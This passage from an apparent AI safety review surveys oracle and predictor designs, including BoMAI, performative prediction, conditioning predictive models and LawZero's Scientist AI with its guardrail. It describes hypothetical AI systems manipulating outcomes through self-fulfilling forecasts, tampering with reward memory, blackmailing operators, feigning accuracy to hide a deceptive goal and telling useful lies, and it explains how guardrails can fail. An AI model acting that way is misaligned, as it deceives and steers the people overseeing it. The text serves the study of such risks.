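This reward leaves room for self-fulfilling predictions. Suppose that without any forecast share A would rise by 8% and share B by 3%, and that naming a share adds 2 points to its rise. Naming B brings it only to 5%, so A remains the right answer. If naming a share adds 6 points instead, naming B brings it to 9%, ahead of A's 8%. Either answer would then prove correct, and the oracle's choice would decide which share rises more. Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question "top answer preserving" if the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle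 says anything. On such questions a low-bandwidth oracle gives the same answer as a counterfactual one. Users may find it hard to tell in advance which questions qualify, since they would need to know both how far ahead the leader is and how strongly people will react.

In return, the oracle can answer questions that no automated system could grade. Suppose a foundation wants to know which research project on a list is most promising. It could fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. The foundation can judge "better" entirely subjectively. A counterfactual oracle couldn't answer this question in the same way, because nobody would fund a project based on a recommendation they never saw.

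The reward must cover only one answer at a time, since safe answers can be dangerous in combination. The same problem arises with several oracles. Suppose the designers are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, which allows 32 answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs 10 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the rest. The designers trust each half, but nobody has checked the 1,024 combinations, and one of them might be the dangerous message e. If the designers can grade the first half and finish with that oracle before running the next, neither oracle gains by contributing to e. If they can grade only the complete answer, both oracles gain from spelling out e together. A question whose answer is a code that either works or doesn't is therefore a bad one to split, even though the complete code is easy to check.

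### A sealed room and a short horizon

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proposes a design that allows a conversation, which a short list of answers does not. The system, called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who exchanges text with it throughout an episode and gives rewards between 0 and 1. When the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn no reward. BoMAI chooses its outputs only to maximise reward in the current episode. A plan to gain power in the outside world can't increase that reward, because the reward is fixed before the plan could work.

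BoMAI learns partly from a human mentor, who takes over for whole episodes when BoMAI expects to learn a lot by watching. These episodes become rarer over time. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, provided the true description of the world is among those it considers.

The design is safe only if BoMAI also believes that outside events can't affect its reward. The computer stores each reward in memory, and someone could change that memory later. BoMAI might conclude that its real reward is whatever number the memory finally holds, and try to trick the operator into having that number changed. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this belief fits past experience just as well as the correct one.

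Cohen and colleagues deal with this by penalising models of the world that need a lot of memory. They separate the computation each model does during an episode from what it does between episodes. Each model's starting weight is proportional to β^ℓ, where ℓ is the number of memory cells it needs during the episode and β is between 0 and 1. A model that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens should need fewer cells than one that tracks outside events. If that is true of every sufficiently accurate model, then as β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually settles permanently on harmless models approaches 1. The evidence for this assumption is slim. Cohen and colleagues found that among the better game-playing programs on a public leaderboard, memory use rose with the size of the game's environment.

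The theorem puts no limit on how long "eventually" takes, and nobody could run the algorithm, since it must consider an enormous range of possible worlds. The arrangement of room, door and reward is easier to reuse, but it requires the operator to reward an answer before seeing how it turns out. BoMAI is therefore rewarded for being convincing, and for being correct only as far as the operator can judge. Cohen and colleagues consider this a safe failure that developers could fix by trial and error, for instance by asking in the next episode for the best argument against the last proposal. That view understates the danger if the operator has already left the room and begun building something from a faulty design.

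"Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence" takes blackmail more seriously. BoMAI could threaten to cause harm in the outside world unless the operator gives it a high reward. The paper replies that BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can defeat any threat by leaving and doing nothing.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Outside AI safety, researchers study the same problem as performative prediction, the term Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) use in *Performative Prediction* for predictions that influence the outcomes being predicted. Their central idea is performative stability. A model is stable if it is the best model for the data that appear after people react to it, so retraining it on those data would not change it.

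The company example shows how ordinary retraining can reach such a point. A model trained on undisturbed data forecasts 6, and the profit comes out at 7.8. Retrained on that result, it forecasts 7.8, and the profit rises to 8.88. The next round gives a profit of about 9.53, and the sequence continues towards 10.5. It converges because each extra unit of forecast adds only 0.6 to the profit. The model never aims to raise profits, yet it ends up publishing the self-fulfilling forecast. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the convergence result to the broad class of learning methods whose average performance catches up with that of the best fixed choice in hindsight.

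Stability guarantees little about how good a model is. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes cases in which methods that look for stable points converge on the worst available model, the one with the highest average error on the data it brings about. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that some methods may favour models with less varied data, which can introduce bias.

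Oesterheld and colleagues asked whether a better scoring rule could make an accuracy-seeking forecaster honest. They count a forecast as honest if it is a fixed point, as 10%, 60% and 90% are in the bank example. They prove that for any strictly proper scoring rule (one where only the true expectation earns the top score), the best-scoring forecast in some situations is not a fixed point, even when exactly one fixed point exists. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the straight-line distance between the highest-scoring forecast's probabilities and the true ones averaged 0.10.

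For questions with two possible outcomes, they found scoring rules that bring the error arbitrarily close to zero, provided there is a known limit on how strongly the forecast affects the outcome. These rules are impractical because the penalty for a small error must be enormously larger at some probabilities than at others. An AI trained this way might learn to forecast well for probabilities near two thirds but badly for those near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) had earlier constructed a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation, but only for two outcomes and in a model that includes audits of the forecaster.

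Oesterheld and colleagues therefore recommend changing what the training optimises. At each step, the trainer treats people's reaction as already settled and adjusts only the forecast, as in the retraining of the company model. Under suitable conditions, this leads to honest forecasts, and the forecaster doesn't select among the fixed points for its own benefit. Which one it reaches depends on accidents such as where training began. This is a concern if a bank could survive under a 10% forecast but collapse under a 90% one.

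### Forecasts for each possible decision

Forecasters can avoid much of the incentive to steer outcomes by making a separate forecast for each decision people might take. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of an epidemic. Suppose the government imposes social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many infections is above one half, and that distancing always works. A forecast above one half then prevents the infections, and any other forecast lets them happen, so no single number can be right. But "many infections without distancing, few with it" is correct whatever the government does. This works as long as the forecast affects infections only through the government's decision.

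The forecaster can still influence which decision people make. Hudson explains this with an example from earlier work by Othman and Sandholm. A decision-maker can choose between two actions. The first has a 50% chance of a good result and the second has a 25% chance. The forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever happens. If it reports both chances honestly, the decision-maker chooses the first action, and the expected score is ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69. If it falsely reports 20% for the first action, the decision-maker chooses the second, which is worse, and the expected score rises to about −0.56 because the result is easier to predict. Nobody tests the false forecast, because nobody takes the first action.

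Hudson's solution is to use two or more predictors and reward each one with its own score minus the average score of the others. Suppose there are two, and the decision-maker believes the more optimistic forecast for each action. If one predictor reports 20% for the first action while the other honestly reports 50%, the decision-maker still takes the first action. The dishonest predictor's expected score is then −0.92 and its rival's is −0.69, so its expected reward is about −0.22. Steering towards an easier question would not help it either, because the question would also be easier for its rival. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the best action and all the predictors forecast its results honestly. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of zero-sum competition can achieve that result.

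Hudson tested the idea in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, deliberately training the models on the effects of their forecasts. Models without competition became more accurate about the action taken and less accurate about the others, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. Models in competition kept improving on both counts. Competition between two slightly different forecasts from the same model also removed manipulation the model had already learned, and did so faster than training the model in a setting where manipulation brought no benefit.

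The proofs assume that the predictors know the same true probabilities and that each treats the others' forecasts as fixed. Two copies of one model may not meet the second condition. If they always give identical forecasts, each scores zero whether they are honest or not, so the competition no longer favours honesty. Predictors also have only a weak incentive to be honest about actions that nobody takes, unless the decision-maker sometimes chooses at random among acceptable actions.

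Boeken and colleagues describe two remedies for a single forecaster. The first is to reward it according to how well things turn out for the person it advises. This aligns their interests, but the person has to write down what they value, and the forecaster gains a stake in how the world turns out, which an oracle was supposed to lack. The second is to reward accuracy after subtracting the part of the score that depends on how predictable the outcome was. With the squared-error score, this means removing V, which leaves −(m − o)². In the bank example, honest forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would then all score zero, while the alarming forecast of 100% would score about −0.003, so the forecaster would no longer gain by causing a run. But estimating V requires at least two outcomes under the same conditions, and a particular bank may fail only once.

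It also leaves the forecaster free to choose among 10%, 60% and 90%. Heitzig argues that this choice is itself a form of agency, since the question gives no grounds for preferring one honest answer to another. Heitzig's proposal is for the oracle to report a set of values fixed by a rule laid down in advance. Let f(C) be the probability of the event if the oracle announces the set C. The oracle must report the smallest set for which

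C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }.

C′ is any narrower answer a reader might take from C. The equation requires that every value in the set would come true under some such reading, and that no reading would produce a value outside the set. A standard theorem guarantees that a smallest such set exists. To find it, the oracle starts with the value that would result if it said nothing, adds the value that would result if it announced the first one, and continues until nothing new appears.

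For the company with an undisturbed profit of 6, this gives 6, then 7.8, then 8.88 and so on, so the final answer is the range 6 to 10.5. That range contains the counterfactual forecast, the profit it would lead to, and the self-fulfilling forecast. The answer is honest but wide, and in other cases the range can leave out possibilities that people would want to know about. Suppose the founder's startup would have a 30% chance of success with no forecast, and repeated forecasts would lower this to 10%. The oracle would report 10% to 30%, even if a forecast of 90% would also have been self-fulfilling. Heitzig offers a variant that includes every self-fulfilling value, which makes the range wider.

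The rule removes the oracle's choice of answer only if the oracle reports its estimates of f honestly. Those estimates cover every answer it could give, but people can observe the effects of only the one it gives. Heitzig also notes that proper scoring rules are poorly suited to eliciting sets, so developers can't simply reward an oracle for reporting the right set.

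## Training predictors that have no stake in outcomes

The reward schemes above assume that a trained oracle pursues exactly the reward its developers wrote down. Training doesn't guarantee this, because it adjusts a network until the outputs score well, and networks that work differently inside can produce the same outputs. A model trained only to predict might therefore still behave like an agent, either because it imitates the agents in its data or because it learned a goal during training.

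Imitation is the simpler possibility, since a model trained on text written by people with goals can continue a threat or a sales pitch much as its author would have. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* cites an Anthropic finding that training models on text mentioning bad behavior makes them more likely to reproduce it.

Goals acquired in training are harder to spot. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) lists several things that a capable language model might be. It might simply predict the world. It might be an agent that maximises its long-run accuracy, and so gives a worse answer now if that makes later questions easier. Or it might be a deceptive agent with an unrelated goal, which predicts well during training only to keep training from changing that goal. All of these could make the same predictions on the training data.

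Hubinger and colleagues argue that deception is less likely in a model trained to predict than in one trained to satisfy human preferences. Human preferences take a lot of information to specify, so it might be simpler for a network to store a short goal of its own and infer what its developers want to see. Predicting what comes next takes almost no information to specify once the network has a good model of the world, so a deceptive goal saves little. They acknowledge a gap in this argument, which is that a predictor must also represent how its data were collected and how to extend that to new cases, and this could take more information than a deceptive model's goal.

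### Asking for text that a powerful AI would have written

A model that only predicts can still give dangerous answers if what it predicts is dangerous. Hubinger and colleagues compare a language model's training data to the view from a camera. In this analogy, a prompt is text the camera has already recorded. The model infers what sort of world would contain that text, then predicts what the camera would record next. Users can specify only what the camera sees, so they can give a page the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" but cannot specify that the page contains one. Given that heading, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote that no single solution exists. When the heading also named a research group, it wrote a report that purported to present one.

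Predictive models become risky when users ask for something better than people are likely to write. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game of chess almost certainly came from human players, whereas by 2022 it almost certainly came from a computer. Similarly, a sufficiently brilliant research paper suggests an AI author. The model then predicts what that AI would write, and if that AI is likely to be hostile, the most accurate prediction is a text designed to manipulate the reader. Following that text's advice would be unsafe even if the model itself were neither hostile nor especially capable. Hubinger and colleagues compare the model to a human researcher trying to say exactly what a malicious superintelligence would say.

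Some invented numbers show how strong the effect can be. Suppose the model thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that people will solve the alignment problem this year. It also thinks there is a one-in-ten-thousand chance that a hostile AI already exists in secret and would publish a convincing fake. If a page then appears to contain a solution, the probability that the AI wrote it is

10⁻⁴ / (10⁻⁴ + 10⁻⁶) ≈ 99%.

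Users could try to rule out AI authors by describing a world in which a war or a solar flare has destroyed the factories that make computer chips. That makes new AIs less likely, but it doesn't lower the probability that an AI already exists, and that AI could have faked the news of the war. If the model assigns the requested text a lower probability than it assigns to such an AI existing, it will usually attribute the text to the AI.

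The other remedies have similar weaknesses. Developers could train only on data from before powerful AI existed, but the model would be much less useful. They could remove AI-written text from the data, though a hostile AI might persuade people to write for it. Users could divide a long research project into short pieces that people might plausibly finish, and run these in parallel. But if each piece independently has a probability p of having a hostile author, users should expect to encounter one after about 1/p pieces. The most dependable remedy is to request only what some group of humans could have produced. Hubinger and colleagues accept that it is essentially impossible to get anything beyond that limit safely with this method.

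Hubinger and colleagues also considered whether a predictor would use its influence on the world. The model's own forecasts never affected its ordinary training data, so training gives it no reason either to take its influence into account or to ignore it. They wanted a predictor that judges how likely a prediction is to be true without ever considering the effects of making it, a property they call consequence-blindness. They found this property hard to define, let alone train, because a forecast can affect the world through many channels, including other AIs that try to guess what it will be.

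### The Scientist AI

LawZero's design, the Scientist AI, attempts something close to this. It has changed since *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposed it in February 2025. That version had a world model that generated theories to explain the data and an inference machine that used the theories to answer questions. To prevent self-fulfilling predictions, the system could answer as though it did not exist or had no effect on anything. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues described an estimator, which gives probabilities, and a generator, which proposes hypotheses and arguments. A few months later, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) defined the estimator mathematically and renamed it the Predictor. The Explainer took over the generator's job. The new version no longer ignores its own influence, and developers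 can ask it what would happen if it gave a particular answer.

Training begins with contextualisation, which separates "X is true" from "someone said X". For example, the Flat Earth Society's website states that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. Contextualisation turns this into a record that the society made the claim in 2025, which is true even though the claim is false. Only direct measurements, program outputs, and proven statements are recorded as facts. Everything else, including the claims in scientific papers, is recorded as something a particular source said. If the internet filled with claims that the Earth is flat, an ordinary language model would become more likely to repeat them, while a model trained on contextualised data should mainly learn more about the people making them.

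With these two forms, a user can ask whether X is true instead of asking what a page about X would say. That would remove the limit that Hubinger and colleagues ran into, if answers in the factual form reflect what is true. But few records outside mathematics and laboratory science take that form, so the model has few direct examples to learn from. Bengio and colleagues therefore require the Explainer to include "X is true" among the possible reasons for the claim whenever a source claims X. The Predictor must then assign X a probability, which training adjusts according to how well the explanation fits the data.

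The training process that Bengio (2025) called "truthification" in the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* relies on the assumption that facts will usually be the best explanations for what sources claim, because one fact can account for many claims by unconnected sources. This is plausible for the shape of the Earth, but less plausible for subjects in which most sources copy each other. Bengio also could not completely rule out that the meanings of the unobserved statements used as explanations would drift during training.

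The Predictor aims at a Bayesian posterior, the probability that someone should assign to a statement after updating their initial beliefs on all the evidence. In symbols,

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ),

where y is the statement, x is the context, P₀ is the initial set of beliefs (the prior), and Dₙ is a fixed dataset of n records. Suppose a new drug has a 20% chance of working, and its manufacturer reports that it works. If the manufacturer would say so 95% of the time when the drug works and 70% of the time when it doesn't, the report raises the chance to only about 25%. The same report from a laboratory that wrongly announces success 5% of the time would raise it to about 83%. Knowing who said something is therefore essential to working out whether it is true.

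Nobody can compute this posterior exactly for questions about the whole world. The Predictor, Q, approximates it by minimising a loss J that is zero only when Q equals Pₙ. Bengio and colleagues call the target honest, even though its answers can be wrong, because those answers depend on the prior and the evidence, not on the effects they might have.

The Explainer helps with questions that are hard to answer in one step. For example, it might sketch several proofs when asked how likely a mathematical conjecture is to be true. The Predictor then judges each step and averages over the results. If the Explainer produces misleading or self-serving arguments, they do little harm because it has no power to approve them. This safeguard is only as good as the Predictor's ability to spot bad arguments.

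Before any answer leaves the system, it goes through a guardrail. The scaffold, which is ordinary code surrounding the Predictor, asks it for the probability of some harm H if the answer q goes out, and again if it doesn't. The scaffold withholds the answer if

logit Q(H | release q) − logit Q(H | withhold) ≥ α,

where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)) is the logarithm of the odds and α is a threshold that the designers choose. In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%, and estimates a 30% chance that saying so would lead to harm. If the chance of harm without the answer were 1%, the difference would be about 3.7, which means that releasing the answer multiplies the odds of harm by 42. The scaffold would give no prediction. The same test could block actions proposed by another AI, a job that some coding tools already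 give to simpler classifiers.

### What consequence-invariant training requires

A footballer who plays for Brazil and wants to predict the World Cup correctly could predict that Brazil will lose, then play badly. LawZero uses this example to show how an accurate predictor can go wrong if it has any way to affect the result. Consequence-invariant training is meant to prevent a predictor from learning to do this. It requires that the training signal never reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of the effects its answers would have.

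This rules out reinforcement learning on real-world results, as well as saving several versions of a model and keeping whichever proves most accurate after release. The Predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers. Training may penalise it for misjudging what effects an answer would have, but not because those effects are bad.

The formal definition uses rearrangements of the future. Take all the ways the world could go, and let σ be a rearrangement that leaves the past alone and preserves every prior probability. It might swap heads and tails in a coin toss next year. Let σQ be the predictor that answers each question as Q would answer the rearranged one. Consequence-invariance then means that, for every such σ,

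- for a predictor, Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx);
- for a loss, J(Q) = J(σQ);
- for a training process, ν(σQₜ | σQₜ₋₁) = ν(Qₜ | Qₜ₋₁),

where ν gives the probability that one training step turns the predictor Qₜ₋₁ into Qₜ. Bengio and colleagues prove that the posterior Pₙ meets the condition for predictors. A half-trained network almost certainly won't, because its errors are lopsided, so they impose the condition only on the loss and the training process.

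In the main example, which has two mirrored targets, a marker on a number line moves one step left or right at a time. The probability that it moves right equals whatever the predictor announces, as long as the announcement is between ¼ and ¾. Any announcement in that range is correct, so accuracy gives the predictor no reason to prefer one over another. A predictor with the goal of bringing the marker to +5, one of the targets, could announce ¾ whenever the marker is to the left of +5 and ¼ whenever it is to the right. The marker would drift to +5 and stay near it, and every forecast would be accurate.

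Now let σ swap left and right, and let b(z) be the amount by which the predictor's announcement at position z exceeds ½. Consequence-invariance requires

b(−z) = −b(z).

A predictor that steers towards +5 breaks this rule because it pushes right with b = ¼ at both +3 and −3. To satisfy the rule, it would have to push equally hard towards −5 at points below zero.

The rule still allows a good deal of steering. Bengio and colleagues point out that a predictor could steer the marker towards 0, which is its own mirror image. It could also steer towards +5 from anywhere on the right and towards −5 from anywhere on the left. More symmetries give more protection. For instance, if the line is a closed loop and the marker starts at a random point, all positions are equivalent and the predictor can't favour any of them. Bengio and colleagues leave open how much protection symmetry would give for real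 outcomes. Few outcomes that people worry about, such as an AI company gaining control of a country's electricity supply, have an obvious mirror image.

### The bound on dangerous predictors

Even if training never rewards harm, it might produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if releasing its answers, after the guardrail has filtered them, would raise the log-odds of H by more than a set amount, A_safe, compared with never answering at all. They group predictors into bands with similar loss and prove that, at every step t of training,

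νₜ(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The left side is the probability that training has produced a dangerous predictor by step t. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. If R_shell were one in a trillion and C_bad were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a billion.

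The proof is short. Within each band, the share of dangerous predictors is at most C_bad × R_shell, so the average over all the bands is too.

The bands are needed because the rarity of dangerous predictors is little evidence that training won't produce them. Accurate predictors are also extremely rare among random networks, yet training finds them because it selects for accuracy. Comparing predictors with the same loss removes that effect and leaves the question of whether training favours dangerous predictors over equally accurate harmless ones.

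To hold, the theorem needs only a finite C_bad and a training process that never reaches predictors that had zero probability at the start. It is useful only if C_bad and R_shell are both small. The argument for a small C_bad rests on consequence-invariance. Because training receives no signal about harm, it could favour dangerous predictors only if danger happened to correlate with something training does respond to, such as the size of its corrections.

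The wider safety case needs several more assumptions:

- The prior and the data must be neutral, so that nobody has chosen them to make honest predictions steer the world.
- Training must give enough weight to questions about harm for errors on them to show up in the loss.
- Any choice that the scaffold makes between possible answers must follow explicit rules that people can audit.
- The ideal posterior must itself be safe behind the guardrail over a whole period of use.

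The last of these is demanding because small increases in risk can accumulate across answers. If α is 0.1, no single answer that passes can raise the estimated odds of harm by more than about 11%. But if the effects of a hundred such answers added up on the logarithmic scale, the odds could rise 22,000-fold. A developer would need some limit on the total increase as well as a limit on each answer.

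The theorem also measures danger using the posterior's probabilities, so a predictor that causes a hazard counts as safe if the data contain too little information to reveal that hazard.

### Are coordinated mistakes really rare?

The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm takes many mistakes that fit together. Bengio and colleagues imagine the Predictor as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would gradually make its users ill. To let this happen, the Predictor might have to misjudge 100 messages for each of 100 users. If one predictor in a hundred makes any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is

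0.01¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰'⁰⁰⁰.

Bengio makes the same argument with the board game Go. If about one move in a hundred is good enough and winning takes a hundred good moves, a player who moves at random wins about once in 10²⁰⁰ games.

The estimate of 10⁻²⁰'⁰⁰⁰ is so small almost entirely because it assumes that the mistakes are independent. But a network answers a practically unlimited range of questions with a fixed set of internal settings, so its mistakes tend to be related. Suppose a network underestimates the risk of any message with a caring tone. That one flaw could produce all 10,000 mistakes. If one network in a million had it, R_shell could be no smaller than about one in a million. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, illustrate the same problem with whole safety techniques. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail at once one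 time in ten billion if their failures were independent, but one time in ten if they were perfectly correlated.

Bengio and colleagues say that their calculation is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. An appendix gives a more careful estimate, in which the share of dangerous predictors in a band after training is at most

exp(K + K₀ + ln N − dΨ).

Here d is roughly the number of ways in which predictors in the band can differ, and Ψ measures how quickly harmful patterns become rare as d grows. N counts the harmful patterns, while K and K₀ measure how much training and the random starting point favour them. Since d is extremely large, the final term should outweigh the others. But according to the appendix, Ψ can collapse if harmful mistakes lie along directions in which the network can vary widely without much change in its loss. A shared flaw like the one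 about tone could be a mistake of this kind.

The guardrail can also fail without any coordination. It compares two estimates of harm, and an uninformed predictor gives the same estimate both times. The difference is zero, so with any positive threshold the guardrail lets everything through. This matters little if the predictor only answers questions, because its answers would be useless, but much more if it checks another AI's actions. A limit on the total estimated risk would be safer in this respect, since a predictor that put every harm at 50% would then block everything.

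A deceptive agent inside the network would be a harder case, because a single hidden goal would coordinate its mistakes. Bengio and colleagues reply that such an agent would either show up in the Explainer's arguments or have to keep giving wrong answers about harm, which raises the loss. They admit that some of what a network knows may never surface in words. This is part of the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, to which they claim only a partial solution. The problem is how to get a model to report what it knows rather than what its training data would show. In the standard example, a model predicts that a camera will keep showing a diamond in a vault, even though it has inferred that a thief will put a screen in front of the camera.

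*Safety from Honesty* reports no experiments, and no test of the bound appears to have been published since. Developers can't directly compute R_shell or C_bad for a real system. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching for dangerous predictors among networks with similar losses, which could show that R_shell is too large but couldn't prove that it is small. They also propose checking whether a model's answers stay consistent when testers paraphrase a question or switch between the factual form and the "someone said" form. LawZero has done related work on whether language models can detect noise in their own processing, which might let a model detect that it is being trained. That work is relevant to deception but doesn't test the bound.

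The paper offers a fallback argument for readers who doubt that C_bad is small. With unlimited computing power, the Predictor would converge on the posterior, and the system would be as safe as the posterior with its guardrail, but real training stops well before that point.

### When people choose between predictors

Even if training doesn't reward predictors for influencing outcomes, the way people choose which predictors to keep could favor those that do. Suppose a company trains ten predictors and keeps the one whose forecasts are most accurate over the following year. In the bank-run example from the previous section, the forecaster that said a run was certain scored better than the honest ones, so the company might well keep a predictor that causes bank runs.

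Bengio and colleagues allow developers to choose between versions of a predictor only by how well they fit a fixed dataset. Developers may add what happened after release to a larger dataset for a later training run, but only as ordinary records.

Such a rule is difficult to follow over many years, because a company that sees its forecasts fail will change something. The damage depends on how often this happens. Choosing one predictor out of ten can make a dangerous outcome at most ten times more likely, even if the dangerous predictor always wins. That would hardly matter if the original probability were one in a billion, but if developers repeated the choice for nine generations, building each from the last winner, the limit would rise to a factor of a billion. Training every predictor from scratch would help, although developers would probably still carry over the methods that had seemed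 to work.

Adding later records to the data is less of a concern if the dataset is contextualised. The company forecast in the previous section drifted upwards because each retraining did not account for the forecast's effect on the latest profit. A contextualised dataset could record both the published forecast and the profit that followed, which would let the Predictor learn how much of the change in profit its forecast had caused.

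### Whether ignoring its influence makes a predictor less accurate

The 2025 version of the Scientist AI had the same drawback as a counterfactual oracle when it answered as though it had no influence. The oracle forecast a profit of 6 for the company, which went on to earn 7.8.

The 2026 version deals with this by treating each published answer as an intervention, a change that someone makes to the world from outside. Developers can ask what the profit would be if the system announced 6, or 8, or 10.5. The scaffold then looks for an answer q that would still be right after its release:

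q = Q(y | x, do(release q)),

where "do" marks the intervention. For the company this gives 10.5. For the bank it gives 10%, 60% or 90%, and something has to choose between them. Fornasiere and colleagues suggested choosing without regard to consequences, for instance by taking the answer that commits least about the future. *Safety from Honesty* also lets the scaffold prefer the answer with the lowest predicted risk of harm, which for the bank would presumably be 10%. The system as a whole would then steer events, but by a rule that people had written down and could inspect. This is a better arrangement than leaving the choice to a network, though it means that someone has to decide which outcomes are better.

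The method depends on the Predictor being right about answers that nobody has released. Fornasiere and colleagues call accurate evaluation of these hypothetical cases an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data. A predictor might learn from these how a forecast changes the behavior of a few volunteers, but it is much less clear that this would carry over to a national election or a financial panic.

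LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement of the paper, says there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". That may be true of the training objective, since the loss penalises dishonest answers as errors, but it isn't true of the whole system. When the guardrail withholds an accurate answer, the person who asked can't use it.

### Misuse and larger agents

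The safety argument covers only hidden goals in the Predictor. Someone could still use its honest answers to cause harm. Fornasiere and colleagues say access to the system will need to be restricted and regulated, but they think a safe public version might need only two rules: users could ask questions only in the factual form, and they couldn't ask how an agent would behave. The second rule is meant to block questions such as what an expert chemist would do next to make an illegal drug. Another copy of the system would filter out questions whose answers were likely to cause serious harm.

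These rules would also exclude many innocent questions. A programmer couldn't ask what an experienced colleague would do about a slow program, for example, although they could ask whether a particular change would make it faster.

The argument also doesn't cover larger systems built around the Predictor. A scaffold can take proposals from an untrusted agent and use the Predictor to check them, and the combination may be an agent even if the Predictor isn't. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a scaffold that proposes installing a software patch while the Predictor forecasts the consequences. It recommends supplementing those forecasts with partly independent controls. Independence matters because the Scientist AI uses the same network to answer questions and to judge whether the answers are safe, so one blind spot could affect both.

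Developers may also want to train the Predictor on the results of the actions it approves, since that would probably make the combined system more capable. Bengio and colleagues warn that this would bring back the pressure their design is meant to remove. Dung and Mai point out that LawZero plans to train its Predictor from scratch, whereas today's leading models learn from ordinary text and then from feedback on their answers. They think the two approaches might be compatible, but that finding out would take substantial experimental work.

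## Why advisory systems are given the power to act

The designs in the previous sections all assume that people want a system that only gives answers. Programmers had systems like that, and within about four years began letting them edit files and run commands. Writers on AI safety had been arguing since at least 2012 about whether this would happen and how much it would matter.

### Tools, planners and services

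At that time the Singularity Institute, a research charity where Yudkowsky worked, expected a very powerful AI to pursue goals, so it wanted to work out which goals would be safe. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012), who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, objected that the institute had neglected a safer kind of system, which he called a tool. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and traffic and displays the best one. The driver can ignore that route, and the program has no goal that tricking anyone would serve.

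In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent start with the same step. Each calculates which action A would maximise some quantity P, given a fixed set of data D. Then

- a tool describes A, its likely effects and the alternatives;
- an agent carries out A.

In nearly all software, programmers can separate calculating the best action from carrying it out. Karnofsky therefore expected that they could build even a superhuman AI as a tool, and he thought people should picture it that way by default. He distinguished tools from the oracles in the safety literature, which other writers usually imagined as confined agents with goals of their own.

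Some people had told Karnofsky that even a tool must act, because it has to collect data. He replied that the tool's data set, D, stays fixed, apart perhaps from a few lookups that people have approved in advance. If more data would help, the tool can say what it needs and why. People could then drop parts of the review in areas where the tool's requests had proved reliable. This is a sensible way to run such a system, but it can also gradually turn a tool into an agent as people grant it more permissions.

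Yudkowsky replied the same year that most of the difficulty lies in the steps labeled "calculate" and "describe". A planner can't check every possible action, even for a Rubik's Cube. Mathematicians and programmers took about thirty years to show that twenty moves always suffice, and they had to invent new methods along the way. A planner that beats people at harder problems would also have to invent methods, and predict how the world would respond to each plan. It would therefore be searching over effects on the world before anyone decided whether to display the result or carry it out.

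Describing the plan is also hard, because the full reasoning may have billions of branches and the program has to choose which parts to show. It might choose the explanation that it predicts will make the user's beliefs most accurate, but then the user's beliefs are among the things it is optimising. If it instead chose the explanation that it predicts will lead to the best results, it could choose a useful lie over the truth. For example, if an adviser predicts that a programmer will reject a good fix for a slow program because the code looks odd, it could get a better result by reporting an invented security hole that the same fix would close.

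Karnofsky's argument works well for route-finding, where the driver can check the map and the program needs a model of the roads but not of the driver. The argument gets weaker as plans become harder to check. But a person who sees a plan can still refuse it, so Yudkowsky's reply doesn't show that displaying a plan is as dangerous as executing it. Yudkowsky accepted that such a planner might be the best design, and mainly denied that it was an obvious or easy one.

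The short forum post *Tools want to become agents* points out another difficulty. When someone asks a tool for the best plan within their means, the tool is one of those means. For example, the most efficient way to speed up a program may be to give the tool access to the code, and a tool that answers honestly would then recommend this.

Karnofsky had also guessed that the difference between tools and agents might explain why so few AI experts seemed worried. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky (2016) reports that he gave up this guess after getting to know the field. He changed his mind about what the experts had considered, which leaves open whether tools are safer.

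*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) makes a different case against building one general agent. It proposes that developers could reach the same abilities through many separate services, each with a limited task. A translation system might draw on vast knowledge of history and chemistry, but its job would end when it returned the translation. One service would be to develop new services, so the range could keep growing without any single system modifying itself. Separate systems could also check each other's work, which is harder to arrange inside one agent.

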